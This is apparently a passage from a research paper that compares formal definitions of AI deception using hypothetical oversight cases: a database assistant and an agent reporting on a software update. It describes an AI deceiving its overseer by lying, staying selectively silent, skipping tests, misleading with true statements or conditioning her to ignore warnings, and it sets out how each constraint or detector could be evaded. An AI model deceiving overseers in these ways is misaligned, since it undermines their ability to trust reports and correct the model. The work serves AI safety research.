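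The database overseer could use a similar check without seeing the records. If damage occurs on one night in five, an honest assistant reports "intact" 30 times in a row only about once in 800 such periods. Suppose she becomes suspicious when an honest assistant would have less than a 5% chance of reporting so few cases of damage. To avoid suspicion, the assistant must then report damage at least three times in 30 mornings. Six cases are expected, so it can still hide about half of them.

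Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a deceiver who knows the check can predict what will trigger it and vary its behavior just enough to pass. A strict check can also reject a sender whose offers really are random, and some strict settings reduced the receiver's own earnings by more than half. Errors in the receiver's model can trigger the check too, so an anomaly isn't proof of deception.

### A constraint that holds only on paper

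The most serious error occurs when the agent models the overseer as harder to mislead than she is. Suppose the assistant assumes she ignores its reports. It predicts that reporting "intact" will leave her estimate of damage at 20%. Predicted task regret and belief misalignment are then both zero, so either constraint allows the report every morning. If she trusts the report, she lets the assistant continue each time, and the company loses an average of 4 a morning.

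The definition by intention can fail for a similar reason. If the assistant thinks she would let it continue no matter what it said, then in its own model it doesn't intend her approval. A rule about literal truth still forbids the false report, because that rule doesn't depend on the target model.

A designer can catch some of these errors by recording the model's predictions and comparing them with the overseer's decisions. In the first example, the model predicts that she will switch the assistant off, so a single approval shows that it is wrong. But her decisions don't always reveal the error. When damage occurs on only one night in ten, she lets the assistant go on after "intact" whether she trusts the report or ignores it. Her estimate of damage falls from 10% to 1.2% if she trusts the report and stays at 10% if she ignores it. To find out whether she trusts it, the designer would have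 to ask her or give her a decision that depends on her estimate.

The danger increases when the agent can influence its model of the overseer. If the same reward trains both the agent's policy and this model, training favors a model in which the overseer is hard to mislead, even if it is less accurate, because it lowers the predicted penalty. Designers should therefore train the model of the overseer separately, on data the agent can't choose or alter.

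The assistant could also change the overseer herself, by raising so many false alarms that she learns to ignore the word "damaged". Its later warnings would then be honest but have no effect, and it could go on working with damaged records. A constraint that measures each morning separately, starting from her current beliefs and habits, would count the early false alarms but miss their lasting effect.

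As a precaution, the designer can apply the constraint under several target models and reject any policy that fails under at least one. In the first example, adding the naïve overseer would rule out a policy of always reporting "intact". The designer has to limit the set to plausible overseers, because even an honest report would mislead someone who took every word to mean its opposite.

### Reading beliefs from language models

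A language model usually has no explicit probabilities for the state of the world or its overseer's beliefs, so an auditor has to infer them. The definition by intentional false belief depends on what the agent believes about the state, and internal signals like the map Arghal and colleagues found could help show this. But a signal that an agent is about to deceive, like the one in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, doesn't show how much the agent expects the overseer's belief to change.

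Behavior also gives some evidence. In the trading experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the models responded to what the manager already knew. This suggests a simple target model, but the effect depended too much on wording for an auditor to estimate a probability from it. The auditor would also have to separate the model's beliefs from its goals, a difficulty Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raised in 2025.

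Even a fairly accurate measure of belief would need careful use. Suppose one report in 100 is a lie, and a detector that reads the model's internal activity classifies 95% of lies and 95% of honest reports correctly. Only about 16% of the reports it flags would be lies. The detector could help an overseer decide which reports to check, but rejecting every flagged report would mostly block honest ones. If the designer also trained the agent to avoid being flagged, the agent might learn to evade the detector instead of becoming more honest.

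Alon and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, applying their anomaly check to language models by comparing a model's output with the output expected in the same context.

The target's beliefs are easier to measure when the target is a person who can answer questions. On a sample of mornings, a designer could ask the overseer, before and after she reads the report, how likely she thinks damage is. The designer would then not have to rely on a language model's guesses about listeners' beliefs, as the experiments by Abdulhai and colleagues did, and could detect changes in belief too small to affect her decision. Repeated questions might make her more suspicious, so the designer should also compare her decisions on those mornings with her decisions on other mornings.

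## Four acts in one oversight decision, judged by every definition

The definitions are easier to compare on a single case, so this section uses a hypothetical one with invented figures. An agent has prepared a software update that is sound with probability 0.8 and faulty otherwise. An overseer can run the update or shut the agent down. Running a sound update is worth 1 to her, running a faulty one is worth −3, and shutting the agent down is worth 0. The agent gets 1 if she runs the update and 0 if she doesn't, whether the update is sound or faulty.

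Without a report, she runs the update, because the expected value of running it is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. That value is positive whenever she is more than 75% sure the update is sound. She assumes that anything the agent states is true with probability 0.95, and she treats silence as no evidence. If the agent reports "sound", her probability that the update is sound rises to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.01), or 0.987.

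| Report | Her probability that the update is sound | Expected value of running it | Her decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sound" | 0.987 | 0.95 | run |
| none | 0.80 | 0.20 | run |
| "faulty" | 0.174 | −2.30 | shut down |

The agent might do any of four things:

- It knows that the update is faulty and says "sound" (the lie).
- It knows that the update is faulty and says nothing (the silence).
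- The update is faulty, but the agent's test showed no fault, and it says "sound" in good faith (the honest mistake).
- The update is sound, but the log contains a harmless warning that would make the overseer shut down, so the agent says there is no warning (the helpful lie).

Each act is a report on one occasion. Several definitions apply only to whole policies, so the result under them also depends on what the agent does on other occasions.

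### The lie

The lie raises her probability that the update is sound from 0.80 to 0.987, when the true value is 0. Belief misalignment is 0.187, so a constraint on belief misalignment forbids the lie, as does a rule of literal truth.

Task regret is 0 because she loses 3 by running the faulty update and would have lost the same 3 without a report. This result depends on the share of updates that are sound. If only 70% were sound, she would have shut down without a report, and the same lie would have a task regret of 3.

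The misalignment figure depends on how much she trusts the agent. If she expects it to say "sound" whatever it finds, her belief stays at 0.80 and the same false sentence produces a misalignment of 0. The figure would probably also be 0 with the whole-number belief estimates that Abdulhai and colleagues used in 2025, because she considers "sound" more likely both before and after hearing the sentence.

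Deceptive inflation needs some adjustment to fit the example, because Lang and colleagues assume that what the overseer sees depends only on the state of the world. They leave out agents that tell her directly how things went, such as a system that manages someone's assets and falsely tells them the assets are growing. The definition still works if the report counts as one more line in the log. The table compares four policies of an agent that can see whether the update is sound.

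| Policy | True return | Believed return | Average overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| honest | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0 |
| always "sound" | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| always silent | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| "sound" if sound, silent if faulty | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Always saying "sound" has a higher believed return and a higher overestimate than either honesty or silence, so it is deceptive inflation relative to both.

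This result also depends on the overseer being wrong about the policy. Lang and colleagues note in an appendix that if she knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the believed return would equal the true return. Always saying "sound" would then look no better to her than silence and worse than honesty, so the definition would not cover it. With such an overseer, a policy can show deceptive inflation only if it really earns her more than the reference policy, which is the opposite of what a designer wants to catch.

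The 2022 definition by Ward and colleagues applies to an equilibrium, so the overseer has to be playing a best response. She happens to be playing one, because although her figure of 0.987 is wrong if the agent always says "sound", the correct figure of 0.80 would also lead her to run the update. Honest reporting would earn the agent 0.8 instead of 1, and if she could see the fault, she would shut down regardless of what the agent said. The agent therefore has an incentive to deceive her. As in the database example with damage on one night in ten, the incentive disappears if she would ignore a report of "faulty".

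The same definition doesn't apply to a single lie by an otherwise honest agent. Such an agent could earn more by lying about every fault, so its policy isn't a best response and there is no equilibrium to judge.

Under the definition by intentional false belief, the lie is deception if the reference policy is honesty. The agent intends her to run the faulty updates, because honesty would earn it just as much if she were certain to run them anyway. She acts as she would if she had seen a sound update, so she counts as believing the update is sound. The agent has seen the fault and doesn't share that belief. If the reference policy is silence, the lie doesn't count as deception, as in the database case.

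Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition of intention allows a set of reference policies, and one suitable policy in the set is enough to establish intention. A designer can therefore include both silence and honesty. Sahbane and colleagues' check takes only one reference policy, which should be honesty.

Under the definition of observation interference, the lie is like a false report about the database. A ban on interfering actions allows the lie unless the agent could have forwarded its test log without giving anything up. A ban on interfering policies forbids a policy of always saying "sound". Emmons and colleagues assume that both players have the same payoff. That isn't true here, so their theorems don't apply, though their comparison of information still does.

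### The silence

If the agent says nothing about the fault, the overseer's belief stays at 0.80, she runs the update, and she loses 3. Task regret and belief misalignment are both 0, and an empty message contains no false statement, but she loses as much as she does from the lie. An honest agent would have saved her 3 here, and would save her 0.6 per update on average.

Whether the silence is deceptive inflation depends on what the agent does when the update is sound. An agent that is always silent leads her to overestimate the result by 0.64 on average, but it passes this definition because its believed return of 0.20 is well below the honest agent's 0.76. An agent that says "sound" when it can and is otherwise silent fails because its believed return of 0.80 is slightly above the honest agent's, even though it behaves identically to the always-silent agent on the day of the fault.

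Lang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an appendix, where a policy hides bad luck and gives up reward to reveal good luck, although it controls neither. The selectively silent agent didn't cause the fault either, but it is to blame for what it lets her see.

The definitions that assume the overseer knows the policy give the opposite result for selective silence. An overseer who knew the policy would learn as much from silence as from the word "faulty". Selective silence therefore doesn't interfere with her observations and is truthful by Ward and colleagues' definition, while constant silence does interfere and isn't truthful. But the overseer in this example treats silence as no evidence, so selective silence misleads her whenever there is a fault.

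Under the definition based on the incentive to deceive, constant silence gives the same result as the lie. Her habits are a best response to constant silence, and if she would act on a report of "faulty", the agent has an incentive to deceive her. Selective silence can't be part of an equilibrium here, because her best response would be to shut down whenever the agent was silent, and the agent would then do better by saying "sound".

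Under the definition based on intentional false belief, both kinds of silence count as deception if the reference is honesty. Each earns the agent 1 instead of 0.8 only because she runs the faulty updates.

### The honest mistake

Suppose the agent can't see the fault directly and relies on a test that is right 95% of the time, whether the update is sound or faulty. The overseer's trust is then exactly right for an agent that reports the test result. The update is faulty but passes the test on 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of occasions, and the agent says "sound" on one of these.

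The report and the state of the update are the same as in the lie, so the results that depend only on them are also the same. Misalignment is 0.187, task regret is 0, and the statement is false. The truth rule therefore forbids the statement, though it would again allow one about what the test showed.

Averaged over all occasions, the agent's reports bring her belief 0.23 closer to the truth, which counts in its favor. A misalignment rule inside the agent's planner would also permit the report, since the agent expects to inform her. But the rule doesn't specifically exempt good faith, because it would permit a guess from an agent that had never run the test. That agent would put the chance of a sound update at 0.8 and would expect the word "sound" to bring her belief 0.11 closer to the truth.

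Deceptive inflation also allows the honest mistake, for reasons that have little to do with honesty. The agent's policy has a true and a believed return of 0.73 and an average overestimate of 0.04. It passes when compared with silence because silence causes a much larger overestimate. It also passes when compared with a perfectly informed honest reporter, which causes no overestimate, because its believed return is lower than the reporter's 0.76.

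The agent looks worse than the perfect reporter only because the test raises false alarms. If the test raised none but occasionally missed a fault, the agent would look slightly better than the perfect reporter and cause some overestimation. Its policy would then be deceptive inflation, no matter how sincere the agent was or how rare the misses were. Compared with silence instead, the policy would be deceptive inflation only if the test missed more than about 81% of faults.

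Oddly, the incentive-based definition counts errors against a well-meaning agent but gives no verdict on a selfish one that behaves the same way. An agent that wants the update to be run would get a payoff of 1 by always saying "sound" and only 0.77 by reporting its test results. Honest reporting isn't a best response for this agent, so the definition gives no verdict. If the agent had the overseer's payoff instead, honest reporting would be an equilibrium, and the definition would count the test's errors against the agent, as it did for the database.

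A policy of reporting every test result doesn't interfere with her observations, whatever the agent's motives, because the agent passes on what it knows.

The definition by intentional false belief is the only one that allows the mistake on the grounds that the agent acted in good faith. The agent believes its report if it would have said "faulty" had it seen a fault.

A bluffing agent, by comparison, says "sound" whatever the test shows. On this occasion both agents see the same reading and send the same report, and the overseer loses 3 either way. But the bluffing agent doesn't believe what it says, because a different reading wouldn't have changed its report. An auditor couldn't tell the two agents apart from that day's log, and would have to alter the test result and see whether the report changed.

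It is less clear whether the bluffing agent deceives her on this occasion. In their worked example, Sahbane and colleagues ask what the agent would do if the target's decision were fixed in every setting, and by that criterion the bluffing agent intends her to run the update. The 2024 definition applies to each setting separately. An honest report of this reading would also have led her to run the update, so relative to honesty the bluffing agent intends her decision only when the test shows a fault. By this definition, it would be deceiving her on those days but not on this one.

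### The helpful lie

In the last case, half of all logs contain a harmless warning unrelated to whether the update is sound. The overseer shuts down if she is at least 90% sure that there is a warning. The agent knows that the update is sound and sees a warning in the log. Suppose first that the agent reports only on the warning.

| What the agent says | Her probability of a warning | Her decision | Her payoff | Task regret |
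| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "no warning" (false) | 0.05 | run | 1 | 0 |
| nothing | 0.50 | run | 1 | 0 |
| "there is a warning" (true) | 0.95 | shut down | 0 | 1 |

A constraint on task regret allows the lie and forbids the true report. Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) argue that their framework can handle white lies if the designer chooses the listener's reward carefully. If the listener is rewarded for accuracy about the warning, the results reverse, with a regret of 0.45 for the lie and −0.45 for the true report.

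Even if we measure only beliefs, the result depends on which beliefs count. The overseer may have her rule because she wrongly thinks that warnings indicate faults. Suppose she thinks an update is sound with probability 0.8625 if there is no warning and 0.7375 if there is one. Her overall probability that the update is sound is still 0.8, and running it stops being worthwhile once she is 90% certain of a warning.

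The false report then raises her probability of a sound update from 0.80 to 0.856, and the true report lowers it to 0.744. If the designer lists only soundness as a fact that matters, the false report has a misalignment of −0.056 and the true report +0.056. If the list also includes the warning, the values are +0.39 and −0.39. To forbid the false report, the designer therefore has to list the warning, even though it is irrelevant to her payoff.

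The rule of literal truth forbids it without any such choice. But the true statement causes a pointless shutdown. Nayebi's guarantee of benefit to the human allows this, because a vigilant overseer has to stop bad updates but doesn't have to let good ones through.

By the definition of intentional false belief, the helpful lie and silence about the warning are both deception relative to honesty, even though the lie benefits the overseer. Without a report, she runs the update, but she would have shut down if she had seen the warning. By the behavioral test, she therefore already falsely believes there is no warning. The agent intends her decision both when it lies and when it stays silent. The definition permits it only to mention the warning, which leaves the overseer worse off by 1.

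The incentive-based definition doesn't apply to this overseer because it assumes she best-responds. An overseer who did would ignore a warning that has nothing to do with the update, so the agent couldn't influence her by hiding it. This overseer mistakenly takes the warning into account, which gives the agent a reason to lie.

Whether a denial counts as deceptive inflation again depends on the whole policy. An agent that denies every warning, whether or not the update is sound, has a believed return of 0.43 and an average overestimate of 0.69. An agent that is honest about warnings has a believed return of 0.21 and an overestimate of 0.34, so the denials are deceptive inflation. An agent that reports every fault and denies warnings only when the update is sound never causes her to overestimate anything, so its denials are not deceptive inflation. She learns less from either denying policy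 than from one that also reports the warnings, so both count as observation interference, and a ban on interfering policies forbids both.

The agent may be able to avoid the lie. If the overseer shuts down because she thinks warnings are a sign of faults, the agent can truthfully tell her both that there is a warning and that the update is sound. Her probability that the update is sound is then 0.982, so she runs it. This fails if she habitually stops at any warning, in which case someone should correct the habit.

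The four cases look different when compared with an agent that tells her everything it knows. The lie and the silence each raise her loss by 3, the honest mistake leaves it unchanged, and the helpful lie lowers it by 1. Task regret would give the same order if its reference were a fully honest report instead of her prior belief. Of the existing definitions, deceptive inflation relative to honesty comes closest, provided the silence is selective and the agent reports its faults when it denies warnings. A designer who objects to the helpful lie needs a reason other than her loss on this occasion, such as the danger of letting an agent judge when lying is good for her.

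### What the agent would do under each constraint

An agent that wants its updates run will look for the permitted policy that gets the most approvals. Suppose the agent is strictly banned from doing whatever a given definition counts as deception, and the overseer keeps responding to reports in the same way. Under most of the definitions, the agent still gets every update run, and the overseer still averages 0.2 instead of the 0.8 she would get from honest reports.

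Under a ban on positive task regret, the agent still says "sound" every time and denies any warning that would stop her. A penalty proportional to regret works better, because reporting a fault has a regret of −3, which turns the penalty into a bonus. Once the penalty's weight exceeds 1/3, the agent reports faults, though it still has no reason to mention harmless warnings.

Under a ban on positive misalignment, the agent stops lying about faults and says nothing. A penalty with a low weight has the same effect. An honest report of a fault brings her belief 0.63 closer to the truth, so the weight has to exceed 1.6 before the bonus makes up for losing her approval. If the designer applies the ban only to the average over all occasions, the agent can keep saying "sound" every time, because most updates are sound and the policy's average misalignment is −0.11.

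An agent bound by the rule of literal truth also stays silent or makes a true remark that she is likely to misread, such as "the installer finished without errors".

A constraint on deceptive inflation relative to honesty lets the agent lie about every fault if it also makes itself look worse in other cases. Staying silent about 32% of the sound updates lowers the believed return to 0.76, the same as for honesty, so the policy passes. The agent loses nothing by this silence, because she runs those updates anyway. Adding silence as a second reference blocks this policy, because the policy causes more overestimation than silence does. The agent can still pass both comparisons by staying silent about every fault and about 7% of the sound updates.

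Selective silence satisfies both a ban on interfering policies and a requirement that policies be truthful in the causal sense. If the overseer knew the policy, she would shut down whenever the agent was silent and would average 0.8. These two constraints are therefore much stronger when the designer also publishes the agent's policy.

Of the seven definitions, only the ban on intentional false belief, with honesty as the reference, makes the agent report faults to an overseer with these habits. The agent can still get around the ban by skipping the test, because it can then stay silent without hiding anything it knows, and the overseer will run the update. To close this gap, the designer has to treat the decision to test as part of the policy and compare that policy with one of testing and reporting honestly. The agent then earns more by not testing only because the overseer runs faulty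 updates, so skipping the test counts as deception.

The outcome also depends on how the designer enforces this definition. The shield by Sahbane and colleagues would keep an initially honest agent from adopting any of the policies that conceal faults, but the designer would need a second check for warnings. Their other method, a path-specific objective, would give this agent, like the database assistant, no reason to prefer one report to another. If the agent ended up silent, she would run every faulty update.

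The table gives the verdicts, with honesty as the reference for deceptive inflation and intentional false belief. The last column shows the agent's best response to a ban.

| Definition | Lie | Silence | Honest mistake | Helpful lie | What the agent does instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task regret | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed, but the true report is forbidden | says "sound" every time and denies warnings |
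| Belief misalignment | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | forbidden if the list includes the warning | stays silent about faults |
| Deceptive inflation | forbidden if it always says "sound" | forbidden only if selective | allowed with this test | allowed if it reports every fault | lies about faults and stays silent about a third of sound updates |
| Observation interference (policies) | forbidden if it always says "sound" | forbidden unless selective | allowed | forbidden | says "sound" or stays silent |
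| Incentive to deceive | forbidden if she would act on "faulty" | same as the lie; no verdict if selective | no verdict for this agent | allowed, assuming a rational overseer | says "sound" or stays silent |
| Intentional false belief | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | reports honestly, or skips the test if the rule permits |
| Literal truth | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | stays silent about faults or says something true but misleading |
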